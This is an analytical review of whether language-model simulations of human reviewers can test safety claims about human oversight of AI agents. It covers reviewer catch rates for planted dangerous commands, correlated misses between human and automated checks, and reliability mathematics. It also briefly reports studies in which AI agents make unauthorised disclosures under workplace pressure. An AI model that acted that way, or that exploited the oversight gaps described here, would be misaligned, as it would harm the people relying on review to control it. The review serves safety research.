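# How valid are language-model simulations of human error for testing sociotechnical safety claims?

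## Human error, safety claims and simulated people

Researchers who study how people and AI systems work together increasingly use language models, the programs behind chatbots, to simulate the people. A simulated person is a model prompted or trained to answer and act as a human would. It may stand in for a customer, a control-room operator or the employee who checks an AI system's work. One purpose of these simulations is to support safety claims, statements that a system is acceptably safe in stated conditions. Engineers call a system sociotechnical when its safety depends on how people, technology, rules and organisation interact. A safety claim about such a system is partly a claim about what mistakes people will make.

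A safety claim might state that a human reviewer will stop 95% of an AI agent's harmful actions. An AI agent is a language model that can act, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Companies often rely on a person to catch its errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems by Pan and colleagues, who found that 74% of the systems relied primarily on human evaluation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that someone has to judge an agent's conduct while it runs, because agents put together sequences of actions that nobody listed in advance and testing before release cannot cover them all.

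### Testing the claim on people

The direct test is to plant harmful actions among ordinary ones and count how many the reviewers stop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that organisations deploying agents do this, with reviewers working under the load they would face in deployment.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of this kind. Claude Code is the company's coding agent, which in manual mode asks the user's permission before running a command. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%). They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

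That is far from 95%. The study's design could have biased the result either way. The testers were not working on their own projects and so had little to lose, but they knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic also published the figures to justify replacing manual prompts with an automated check. The catch rate measured for commands may not apply to plans, since Claude Code's users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval.

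Such studies are expensive because each person yields so little data. A tester who has spotted one planted command will watch for the next. If reviewers actually stop 97% of harmful actions, an experimenter needs a little over 600 independent planted actions to have an 80% chance of showing that the true rate is above 95%, with a 5% risk of a false confirmation. Testing the night shift takes another 600, and so does testing the next version of the agent.

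Observing people more closely takes more work per person. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, recruited 44 people and kept 36 for analysis. Each did six programming tasks with a coding agent while smart glasses recorded their gaze and a watch recorded their pulse. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, an error that passed the visible checks. The study produced only 71 usable observations of silent defects. Participants fixed 28 of these, or 39%, give or take at least 11 percentage points from chance alone, and the rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Asking participants how they did could not have replaced these measurements, because in 34 of the 43 failures they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) used three user studies to examine how the display of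 an agent's steps affects checking, and found that people missed small errors with large effects.

Anthropic's vendor changed only the words on the screen, so a wrong approval did no damage. But researchers should never make an exhausted operator handle a real plant emergency, or let a distressed person act on a chatbot's bad advice, to see how often it ends badly. Safe substitutes for such tests tend to be artificial, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that controlled studies of oversight consist mostly of artificial verification tasks.

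Simulation is appealing because a program can run ten thousand review sessions overnight, at any workload, without hurting anyone. Whether those sessions contain the errors that people would have made depends first on the type of error.

### Kinds of human error

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes slips, lapses, mistakes and violations. In a slip, the person does something other than what they intended, such as pressing "approve" instead of "deny". In a lapse, the person forgets a step, such as checking where an upload is going. Slips and lapses happen in familiar work that no longer demands concentration, and training cannot eliminate them. A mistake is an intended action based on a wrong judgement, as when a reviewer approves a deletion command in the false belief that it clears temporary files. People make mistakes when a situation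 is new to them or their training was poor. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule, usually a well-meant attempt to get the job done with less trouble.

HSE uses "error" only for unintended failures and classes violations separately. A claim about reviewers needs a wider sense of human error that covers slips, lapses, mistakes and violations, because the harmful command runs whichever way the reviewer failed. Automation bias, the habit of relying too heavily on automated advice, also spans more than one of these types, since it can contribute to both a mistaken approval and a forgotten check.

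Experiments can easily leave out violations. Suppose company policy requires a person to review every command. A developer can break the policy by switching off the prompts, which leaves no prompt to misjudge. An experiment that shows every simulated reviewer every prompt cannot capture this violation. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have used the mode that bypasses permission checks or have clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (text instructions that control a computer directly). The product allows this, so it is a violation only where an employer forbids it.

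### From errors to probabilities

Since the 1960s, engineers have used human reliability analysis to estimate how likely people are to fail at safety-relevant tasks. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice through several generations of methods. In SPAR-H, one of the simpler methods, the analyst picks a predefined task type and adjusts its baseline probability of failure for eight factors in the person's situation.

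Suppose a rested reviewer with time to think misses 2% of harmful actions, time pressure doubles the chance of a miss, and a heavy workload triples it. Under both pressures, the miss rate is 0.02 × 2 × 3 = 0.12, so the reviewer stops only 88% of harmful actions. A claim that the reviewer stops at least 95% is then true when the reviewer is rested and unhurried but false under both pressures. A safety claim therefore has no definite truth value unless it specifies the conditions it covers.

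NRC, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, has a newer method called IDHEAS-ECA with more psychology in it. The analyst describes a human action in terms of five functions: detection, understanding, decision-making, execution, and coordination between teams. Each function can fail in specified ways. NRC lists mental fatigue, interruptions, stress and task complexity among the conditions that affect those failures. The analyst also estimates the chance that the person runs out of time. If that chance is P<sub>t</sub>, and the chance of failing for mental or organisational reasons is P<sub>c</sub>, the overall probability of failure is

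P = 1 − (1 − P<sub>t</sub>)(1 − P<sub>c</sub>).

With P<sub>t</sub> = 0.03 and the 0.12 from before, P comes to about 0.146, and the reviewer stops some 85%.

The arithmetic is easier than getting reliable data. Xiao and colleagues list scarce data and dependence on expert judgement among the field's lasting problems. They also criticise the early methods for inconsistent judgements and too little validation against simulator data. HSE warns companies against quoting precise probabilities of human failure, usually very low ones, without documenting where they came from. Much of the nuclear data comes from simulators of conventional reactors and is a poor guide to how a programmer treats the sixtieth permission prompt of the day. Simulated people would meet a real need if they could supply the missing numbers.

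### How to build a simulated person

Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating LLM in Agent-Based Social Simulation*, describe the language model as the "cognitive architecture" of a simulated person, replacing the hand-written rules of older simulations. The builder first writes a role prompt, or persona prompt, which assigns the model a character to play, such as a developer with six years' experience at the end of a long shift. A program then sends the model a permission request and records the reply.

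The model keeps nothing between requests, so with each new request the program sends the dialogue so far, or a summary of it once it has grown long. This procedure doesn't cause human fatigue, so if simulated reviewers miss more commands late in a session, either the long text has degraded the model's performance or the model is imitating a tired person. Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, treat context overload as the machine counterpart of fatigue, but there is no obvious reason why it should begin at the same point as human fatigue or grow at the same rate.

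A simulated error rate also depends on how the program samples the model's output. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, and the program draws one at random. A setting called the sampling temperature, T, changes these probabilities by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to one. For example, a simulated reviewer with only two possible answers might, at T = 1, deny a dangerous command with probability 0.9 and approve it with probability 0.1. The odds are 9 to 1 in favour of denial. At T = 0.5 they become 81 to 1, and the error rate drops to 1.2%. At T = 2 they become 3 to 1, and the error rate rises to 25%. With the same model, persona and command, the experimenter can get any error rate between zero and 50% by changing the temperature, which is a good reason to distrust an absolute rate that nobody has checked against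 people.

Some builders also fine-tune the model, training it further on records of what real people said or did, so that its probabilities move towards theirs. This requires human data from a similar task, but people often use simulations because such data is scarce.

Developers train commercial models to be helpful and harmless. Taillandier and colleagues warn that this training sanitises simulated behaviour, removing realistic but ugly conduct and leading researchers to underestimate risk. They also distinguish human biases that a simulation should reproduce, such as loss aversion, from artefacts of the model's training, such as a tendency to agree with the user. The two can look identical in a simulation. If a simulated reviewer approves everything, it may be behaving like a person worn down by approval prompts, or it may only be showing the model's tendency to agree, and a researcher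 can't tell which from the approval rate alone.

To simulate a team, the program gives each simulated person a role prompt and a separate memory, and passes messages between them. A simulated supervisor then has only the information that the simulated operator reported. However, one model usually simulates the whole team, so its members may all overlook the same things.

### Stand-ins for people and workers in their own right

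Similar simulations are also used to test AI agents, and the results are easy to misread as evidence about people. *Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) places an AI agent in a simulated workplace with a simulated user as its boss, other agents as colleagues, and a long-term memory. In some set-ups, the boss presses for action before approval, the colleagues treat shortcuts as normal, or the memory contains resentments. Across 210 tasks, 16 organisational set-ups and six models, the rate of unauthorised disclosure rose from 16.5% with none of these bad influences to 60.1% with two, then fell to 50.3% with all three.

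These findings are about AI workers, so they need no comparison with humans. Concluding that human employees leak documents at such rates under a bullying boss would require extensive evidence of how people behave in the same situation. Luo and colleagues report patterns that match research on misconduct by human employees, but also cases that show the human and machine mechanisms differ. Bellay and colleagues start from a list of twelve causes of human error, including complacency, stress and distraction, and look for the counterpart of each in AI agents so that they can borrow safety practice from human workplaces. Similar causes do not establish that a model cast as a human reviewer would fail when a human reviewer would.

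### What a simulation may have to get right

How closely a simulated person must resemble a real one depends on the research question. Here are five things a researcher may ask of a simulation, from least to most demanding.

1. That an error can occur. One simulated reviewer who approves a dangerous command, for a reason that a person might share, is enough to put that failure on a list of hazards to investigate. A run with no failures proves little, especially if the model's training has suppressed them.
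2. Which of two conditions is worse. Anthropic's testers did worse after 50 prompts than at the start. A simulation with the same ordering could support a decision to shorten sessions even if all its percentages were wrong.
3. By how much. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% to about 5%. Simulated reviewers who went from 96% to 94% would have the direction right and the size badly wrong, and a manager might conclude that shorter sessions were not worth the trouble.
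4. How often, in absolute terms. The 95% claim sits here. To test it, simulated reviewers have to miss harmful actions about as often as real ones do, in the conditions that the claim names.
5. How errors cluster. Misses may pile up on the same people, commands or moments, and this decides what a second safeguard is worth. Anthropic ran its automated check on the same 1,053 commands, and the check let 116 through. The human testers had stopped 6 of those 116, about 5%, against 13.6% overall. A person behind the automated check would have added less protection than the two separate averages suggest. Engineers call it coincident failure when several people or safeguards miss the same hazard on the same occasion, and a simulation can match every average and still get its frequency wrong.

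There are two grades of evidence that a simulation succeeds at any of these. A simulation has face validity if its output looks right to informed judges or fits the known story. It has predictive validity if it correctly predicts human behaviour that was not used to build it. Face validity is now easy to achieve. Taillandier and colleagues cite a version of the Turing test in which judges took the model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. But a model that talks like a person may not overlook a dangerous command as often as a person does. A transcript in which a simulated reviewer complains of the late hour and then approves the deletion is persuasive even if simulated reviewers make that mistake more or less often than real ones.

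To test predictive validity, a researcher could build the simulated reviewers, tune them on human data from the first few prompts of a session, fix the temperature, and record their catch rate after 50 prompts before anyone looks at what the human testers did. If the human result was published before developers collected the language model's training text, however, the model may be recalling that result. A correct answer would then be weak evidence that the simulation can predict the next, unpublished experiment.

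## Why the pattern of errors matters as well as the average

Suppose a simulation passes such a test. Its simulated reviewers miss 10% of harmful actions, and real reviewers in an unpublished experiment also miss 10%. A company then has three people check every action, any one of whom can stop it. If their errors are independent, all three will miss one harmful action in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But the reviewers may tend to miss the same actions, in which case the rate can be ten or more times higher even when the 10% is exactly right.

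### Hazards that are hard for everyone

Let p be the chance that a randomly chosen reviewer misses a particular hazard. For a command that deletes a folder called "production", p might be 0.01. For one that quietly widens a file's permissions, it might be 0.5. If k reviewers work separately, the chance that they all miss that hazard is p<sup>k</sup>. The chance that they all miss a randomly chosen hazard is the average of p<sup>k</sup> over all hazards, counting each as often as it occurs. With E[ ] for "the average of", this is

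P(all k miss) = E[p<sup>k</sup>].

The tempting calculation takes the average first and multiplies afterwards, which gives m<sup>k</sup>, where m = E[p] is the average miss rate. For two reviewers, a little algebra shows how far apart the two answers are. Since (p − m)² = p² − 2mp + m², and the average of 2mp is 2m²,

E[p²] − m² = E[(p − m)²].

The right-hand side is the variance of p, which measures how much the hazards differ in difficulty. It can't be negative, so two reviewers jointly miss at least a fraction m² of the hazards, and exactly m² only if every hazard is equally hard. Similarly, E[p<sup>k</sup>] ≥ m<sup>k</sup> for larger k. This is because the curve p<sup>k</sup> bends upwards and so never drops below its tangent at p = m, and the average height of that tangent over the hazards is m<sup>k</sup>.

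Suppose 80% of hazards are easy and a reviewer misses 2.5% of them, while the other 20% are hard and a reviewer misses 40%. The average miss rate is 0.8 × 0.025 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.10. The share of hazards that three separate reviewers all miss is 0.8 × 0.025³ + 0.2 × 0.4³ = 0.0128, or 1.28%, and nearly all of those hazards are hard.

| Number of reviewers | All miss, if hazards differ in difficulty | All miss, if every hazard is equally hard | All miss, if the reviewers are copies |
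|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 3.25% | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | 1.28% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.51% | 0.01% | 10% |

The last column is for reviewers who always agree with one another. Simulated reviewers come close to this when they share a model and a prompt and the temperature is near zero. The average error rate is the same in all three columns of miss rates, whether the reviewers are simulated or human.

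The first reviewer catches 90% of all hazards. The third reviewer is just as good but catches only about 61% of the hazards that the first two both missed, because most of those are hard to catch.

### Programs that fail together

The pattern of errors also matters in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and a majority vote is supposed to hide the faults of any single version. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) shows that writing versions separately doesn't guarantee that they fail independently, contrary to what the method's early supporters had assumed. It defines an intensity function, the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on a given input, which corresponds to p above. It proves that randomly chosen versions fail independently only if this proportion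 is the same for practically every input, which Eckhardt and Lee considered unlikely in most applications.

The programmers in their model never communicate, so the dependence between failures does not come from copying. On any given input, their versions fail independently. When the input is unknown, the failures are dependent because one version's failure is evidence that the input is hard. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) shows that if one version has failed, the chance that a second fails on the same input is m + Var(p)/m, where m is the mean and Var(p) the variance of the failure probability p across inputs. In the reviewers' case, that is 0.10 + 0.0225/0.10 = 32.5%. So a second reviewer who misses one hazard in ten overall will miss about one in three of those that a colleague has missed.

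When failures are rare, programs can fail together far more often than independence predicts. In an artificial example with five inputs and four possible programs, Littlewood and colleagues get a failure rate of 0.58% for one program and 0.37% for two failing together. Multiplying the individual rates would give 0.0034%, which is too low by a factor of about 110. Eckhardt and Lee considered hypothetical programs that each fail on about 2 inputs in 10,000. If the programs failed independently, a vote among five of them would fail less than once in a billion inputs, but when some inputs are harder than others, it takes seventeen programs to reach that rate.

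Adding reviewers can also make a majority vote more likely to miss a hazard, which doesn't happen when any one reviewer can call a stop. Suppose 60% of reviewers would miss an especially deceptive hazard. Three reviewers deciding by majority miss it 64.8% of the time, and five miss it 68.3% of the time. Eckhardt and Lee found the same effect in software, where adding program versions makes the vote worse on inputs that more than half of the versions get wrong.

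John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students write a missile-interception program from the same specification, then ran every version on a million random inputs. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if failures had been independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. Combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the entrance test. Two or more of these failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected under independence. Many of the programs made the same geometrical error, using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

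Using different products didn't prevent this. Ron and colleagues compared 158 pairs of failing programs written by different agent systems, and in 87 pairs the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The agents were writing code, not imitating people, so the experiment doesn't measure how simulated reviewers behave. But it is a good reason not to assume that using several companies' models makes a panel of simulated reviewers diverse.

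Redundancy still reduced failures. A majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. The average gain in the Knight–Leveson experiment was larger, about a factor of ten, though Littlewood and colleagues point out that some three-program systems were less reliable than some single programs. A second or third check usually helps, but you can't work out how much from an average miss rate alone.

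### One overseer, many warnings

So far the hazards have differed and the reviewers have been interchangeable. Littlewood and Miller (1989) showed in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* that inputs and programs can swap roles in Eckhardt and Lee's model, so the same mathematics applies when the reviewer is fixed and the hazards vary. In that case, p is one reviewer's miss rate, and E[p<sup>k</sup>] is the chance that a randomly chosen reviewer misses k warnings in a row.

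Suppose that 90% of overseers miss 2% of warnings, while the other 10% miss 82%, perhaps because they have stopped reading them. The average miss rate is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.10. The chance that a randomly chosen overseer misses five warnings in a row is 0.9 × 0.02<sup>5</sup> + 0.1 × 0.82<sup>5</sup>, or 3.7% (about 1 in 27). If every overseer missed 10% of warnings, the chance would be 0.1<sup>5</sup>, or 0.001% (1 in 100,000).

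The pattern of errors matters wherever an accident requires several failures by the same person. An AI agent that is slowly copying out a customer database may trigger five warnings, and a person who read any one of them could stop it. If a safety claim is based on a simulation in which overseers miss each warning independently 10% of the time, the loss of the whole database will appear extremely unlikely.

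Such a simulation would also mislead a manager about remedies. Sending each warning to a different, randomly chosen overseer brings the chance of five straight misses back down to 0.001%, if the warnings are equally hard. Finding and retraining the inattentive tenth could bring the average miss rate itself down to 2%. Both measures would look pointless in a simulation where all overseers are the same, because no overseer would be less attentive than the rest.

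### Too alike in two ways

If the probability p of missing a hazard has average m, its variance can be anywhere from zero to m(1 − m). At zero, every hazard is equally hard to catch, or every reviewer is equally careful. At the maximum, p is always 0 or 1, so each hazard gets past everybody or nobody. The variance for real reviewers is somewhere in between, and a simulation's can be too low or too high.

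Homogeneity, a lack of variety among simulated people, can therefore bias a safety estimate in either direction. If it removes the differences between careful and careless people, long runs of misses disappear and the system looks safer than it is. The system looks more dangerous than it is if homogeneity makes simulated people fail on the same hazards, because extra reviewers then seem to add nothing. A single simulation that uses one model with one prompt at a temperature near zero can do both. If it misses 10% of hazards, it gives a joint miss rate of 10% for the three-reviewer system above, when the true rate is 1.28%. For the five warnings, with misses scattered at random among them, it gives 0.001% when the true rate is 3.7%. The common advice to treat simulated results as "conservative" or "optimistic" therefore makes little sense until somebody has said which claim the results are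 for.

Adjusting the sampling temperature won't reliably fix this. A low temperature pushes each p towards 0 or 1, so the reviewers make nearly the same errors. A very high temperature pushes each p towards 0.5, which makes all hazards look equally hard. A researcher who chooses the temperature to match the human average can't also adjust it to match the spread. Researchers need to measure how alike simulated people are and compare the result with human populations.

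### Dependence rules for human error

Human reliability analysts have had rules for dependent errors since at least 1983, the date of the handbook for THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. As Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, explain, THERP calls two tasks dependent if success or failure at one affects the chance of failing at the other, whether one person does both tasks or different people do them. The analyst chooses one of five levels of dependence. If a person would fail the second task with probability p taken alone, the probability after a failure at the first task is

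P(second fails | first failed) = a + (1 − a)p,

where a is 0 for zero dependence, 1/20 for low, 1/7 for moderate, 1/2 for high and 1 for complete dependence. For a second reviewer with p = 0.10, this gives 10%, 14.5%, 22.9%, 55% and 100%.

The 32.5% from the earlier example lies between moderate and high dependence. Setting THERP's expression equal to m + Var(p)/m gives a = Var(p)/(m(1 − m)), which is the variance as a fraction of its largest possible value. For the three reviewers, a is 0.25. The software engineers' variance and the nuclear analysts' degree of dependence are two ways of writing the same quantity, at least for a pair of equally good reviewers.

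The explanations differ, however. Eckhardt and Lee's programmers never influence each other. Whaley and Kelly, writing about whole actions in a power plant, trace dependence to a mindset. Operators form a wrong picture of the situation, so later actions that rest on it are likely to be wrong too. New information breaks the dependence if it changes the picture, but a new crew may not, because an organisation's culture can carry the same mindset from one shift to the next. The type of error also matters. Whaley and Kelly see no reason to expect a second error after a slip by someone who understands the situation correctly, but they consider one more likely after a mistake. A simulation of two reviewers would need both sources of dependence. If the second reviewer reads the first one's note, "looks like routine clean-up, approved", their judgements are no longer separate, and the formula E[p<sup>k</sup>]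 no longer applies.

THERP's values are a poor check on a simulation because they are close to guesses. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, report that the 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2 have no documented technical basis, that the handbook recommended revising them as data came in, and that analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. Yang and Park estimated a for eight pairs of actions, using data from student operators who raised the power of a simulated reactor, and got values from about 20% to 100%. Each estimate rests on 12 to 16 trials with only one or two double failures. The same operator performed both actions in each pair, so the estimates are weak evidence about two separate reviewers. All eight pairs had at least one double failure, which biases the estimates upwards.

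The NRC's newer method drops the five levels. Analysts instead ask whether two actions share a function or system, a time, personnel, a location or a procedure, and then work out how failure at the first would change the conditions for the second. This approach is more informative for simulation builders because it identifies factors they could vary, but it still needs human data to support it.

### Does an AI check multiply the protection?

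Many proposals for safe AI use now rely on a person and an AI system checking the same work. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) argues for this arrangement in laboratories. Current models had identified fewer than 70% of laboratory hazards on a benchmark called LabSafety Bench, and its creators concluded that the models were unsafe to deploy. Radpour objects that nobody has to rely on the model alone. If a researcher catches 80% of hazards and a weak AI assistant catches 60%, together they miss only 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% and catch 92%.

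This argument draws on the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model of accidents. Each safeguard is a slice of cheese with holes in it, and an accident happens only when the holes in all the slices line up. Radpour adds an AI slice and argues that its holes are in different places from the human ones, because a language model doesn't get tired, develop tunnel vision in an emergency or grow used to bad practice over months of routine work.

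The multiplication is correct if the human and AI misses are independent. Littlewood and Miller's extension of the software model shows what happens otherwise. They allowed two versions to come from different development methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. If h is the chance that the person misses a given hazard and a is now the chance that the AI misses it, then

P(both miss) = E[h] × E[a] + Cov(h, a).

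The last term, the covariance, is positive if the same hazards tend to be hard for both and negative if the hazards that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Littlewood and Miller therefore allowed for the possibility that the two fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and colleagues call this perhaps only a mathematical curiosity for software, since nobody could justify assuming it in a real application. A human and a language model differ more than two teams of programmers do, so Radpour's hope is more reasonable here, but confirming it would require measuring the covariance.

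If a person catches 80% of hazards and an AI catches 60%, and neither influences the other, the share of hazards that both miss can be anywhere from 0% to 20%. At 20%, the AI catches nothing that the person would have missed. Even a moderate overlap in their misses considerably reduces the AI's contribution. Suppose that half the hazards are easy, with the person missing 5% and the AI 10%, and half are hard, with the person missing 35% and the AI 70%. Their average miss rates are still 20% and 40%. But if their misses are independent within each half, both miss 12.5% of all hazards, compared with 8% if their misses were independent overall. Adding the AI then lowers the miss rate by 7.5 percentage points instead of 12.

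Radpour's reasons for expecting little overlap apply best to lapses of attention and are weaker for mistakes. If a written protocol doesn't mention that a solvent will be poured near a source of static electricity, a person and a model working from it may both miss the danger, even if the person is paying full attention.

Errors can also become correlated through the person's reaction to the AI. Radpour acknowledges that the most dangerous situation is one where people defer to wrong AI output, but holds that errors stay largely uncorrelated when the AI only advises or audits. Automation bias makes that doubtful, because people may take the assistant's silence as a sign that there is no hazard. The AI misses 40% of hazards. If the person, reassured by its silence, misses half of those instead of a fifth, the joint miss rate is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, the same as with no AI. If the person misses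 more than half, the assistant makes the laboratory more dangerous. The break-even point is lower if the person ignores some correct warnings.

As evidence, Radpour cites clinical studies in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. These studies support the claim that an imperfect assistant can help, but they don't test whether the clinicians' and AI's error rates can be multiplied to get the combined rate. That test would also require the AI's own error rate on the same patients, which would have to be about 55% for the results to fit independence.

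Anthropic's test with planted commands comes closer, because it recorded human and automated decisions on the same items. The testers stopped 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check let through, compared with about 16 expected if the two sets of errors were independent. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a shortfall. About 10.4% of commands got past both checks, only slightly more than the 9.5% expected under independence, but the difference was small only because the testers caught so few commands overall. With better reviewers, the same kind of overlap would increase that share by more.

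If Radpour is right that language models and people have different blind spots, a language model playing the person may have the AI checker's blind spots instead of human ones, and the simulation will then overstate how often both miss the same hazard. Matching people's average catch rate and the spread of difficulty across hazards doesn't fix this, because the simulated person must also find the same hazards hard that real people do. To test whether it does, researchers need to show the same hazards to real people and the AI checker and count how many both miss. This takes a larger sample than estimating either average, because double misses are rarer.

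## Experiments on individuals: do models make the mistakes people make?

In many studies, psychologists and education researchers have given people and language models the same tasks and compared their errors. The tasks are mostly memory tests, puzzles, school exercises and everyday judgements, so the results are only indirect evidence about reviewers and operators. But most of the tasks have agreed right answers, which makes errors easy to count.

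A simulated person's errors can resemble human errors in four ways. They can be equally frequent, occur on the same items, be of the same kind, or change in the same way when the task gets harder or its wording changes. A simulation can match human errors in any one of these ways without matching them in the others.

### How often models err

An early comparison, *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023), simulated participants in four classic experiments with OpenAI's models, giving each participant a different title and surname. The simulations roughly reproduced the human results in three of the experiments. In Stanley Milgram's obedience study, 26 of 40 people kept giving what they believed were electric shocks up to the highest level, as did 75 of 100 simulated people.

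In the fourth experiment, Aher and colleagues asked simulated participants for numbers that most people can only guess, such as the melting point of aluminium. In the most extreme case, most simulated participants gave the exact answer on each of ten questions. Aher and colleagues called this the hyper-accuracy distortion, using "distortion" for a systematic difference between simulated and real people, as opposed to a bias that both share. They suspected that it came from the training that makes models more truthful, because earlier models didn't show it.

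Newer models still answer too well when told to imitate weaker students. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), American fifth-graders (about ten years old) answered 68.7% of questions correctly, while six models told to answer as fifth-graders all scored above 95%. GPT-4o-mini, the oldest OpenAI model in the test, got 95.8% and GPT-5.4 got 97.4%. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) uses the term "competence leakage" for cases where a simulated learner's answers show knowledge the assigned character shouldn't have. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues on more than 20 models, whose scores didn't consistently match the level of student they were told to play (weak, average or strong). The most capable models were particularly bad at suppressing their knowledge.

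Training for truthfulness is probably only part of the reason models make fewer mistakes than people. According to *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), models not yet trained as assistants reproduce many typical human errors, but they also usually err less often than people.

The gap between models and people is clearest in memory, because human limits there are so well known. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 people with nine models on ten memory tasks. In the digit span task, participants see a sequence of digits one at a time and then repeat it. People managed 6.88 digits on average, while every model repeated sequences of up to twenty without error. All nine models still made no errors when told to simulate a human participant. Reminding them that human memory is limited made only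 a few perform more like people.

A built-in limit worked better. Wang and colleagues had each model read the material, write at most four short notes, and answer from the notes alone. Four is roughly the number of chunks that psychologists think people can hold in mind at once. This brought the scores considerably closer to human ones, especially on short-term memory tasks. The measure of closeness was

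similarity = 1 − ∫ |F<sub>human</sub>(t) − F<sub>model</sub>(t)| dt,

where F(t) is the share of participants who score t or less, on a scale from 0 to 1. It equals 1 when the two sets of scores have the same distribution. But it takes no account of which items participants got wrong or what they answered instead.

### Which items they get wrong

*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) compared the errors that people and two language models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-27B, made on puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The human answers came from an existing dataset of more than 1,700 people, who solved 59.9% of the puzzles on a single attempt. GPT-OSS-120B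 solved 25% at low reasoning effort, 51% at medium and 72% at high, where effort sets how much reasoning it writes out before answering. Qwen3.5-27B solved 81%.

A researcher could therefore get close to the human success rate by adjusting how much the model reasons, but that wouldn't make the model fail on the same puzzles as people. LeGris and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.30 to 0.34 between human and model success rates over 400 puzzles, whichever model or setting they used. (It would be 1 if the puzzles had the same order of difficulty for people and models, and 0 if the two orders were unrelated.) The correlations between different models and settings were higher, at 0.49 to 0.82. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) reports that models also agreed more with each other than with the human data about the difficulty of medical and school examination questions.

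LeGris and colleagues' models were solving the puzzles as well as they could, with no instruction to imitate anyone. Models that simulate students can match people more closely. In *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), the difficulty of mathematics questions for simulated students correlated with their real difficulty at up to 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 for three school grades. Correlations this high are good enough to screen questions before trying them on real students. Models that were weaker at mathematics mostly gave better predictions. However, the most popular wrong answer among simulated students often differed from the one that real students chose.

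### What kind of mistake they make

LeGris and colleagues compared the kinds of mistakes that people and models make on the ARC puzzles. They started with a short program that solves each puzzle correctly. For each wrong answer, a language model proposed small edits to the program, and the researchers ran the edited versions and kept any that produced exactly that answer. This gave them a possible faulty rule for about half of the human errors they analysed and for 52% to 63% of the models' errors.

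People and models tended towards similar faulty rules, which were simpler than the true one or explained only some of the examples. Both often used the wrong feature, for instance by recolouring the rightmost object when the true rule was to recolour the rarest. LeGris and colleagues then trained classifiers to tell human from model errors on the same puzzle by the edits involved. They scored the classifiers by the chance of ranking a randomly chosen model error as more machine-like than a randomly chosen human one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores were 0.65 to 0.69 for all the models' errors together. For the two configurations that solved more puzzles than people do, they were 0.57 to 0.63, which was not reliably better than guessing, so the errors these better models still made looked more human.

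This is some of the best evidence in favour of simulation, though it covers only part of human error. The classifiers used only simple counts of program operations, on 56 puzzles, and nobody knows how similar the other half of the errors are. LeGris and colleagues had also filtered out human answers that looked like failures of execution, so the comparison covered what HSE calls mistakes and left out most slips and lapses.

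Memory errors are closer to lapses, and models imitate them poorly. When Wang and colleagues reminded models that human memory is limited, 87% of the models' wrong digit sequences had the right length, compared with 55% of people's. In a typical error, a model repeated a long sequence correctly except for a digit or two in the middle. The version with four notes often gave the beginning of the sequence and dropped the rest instead.

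Errors also clustered differently in people and models. After one wrong digit, people got the next one wrong 71.2% of the time, compared with 56.1% for the models with the reminder and 94.1% for those with four notes.

Such differences could mislead a designer. Suppose operators have to copy a long code from memory, and a proposed entry form rejects codes of the wrong length. If people and models err as they did in this experiment, the form would catch 45% of people's wrong entries but only 13% of those from models with the reminder. A test on simulated operators would therefore make a useful safeguard seem not worth its cost.

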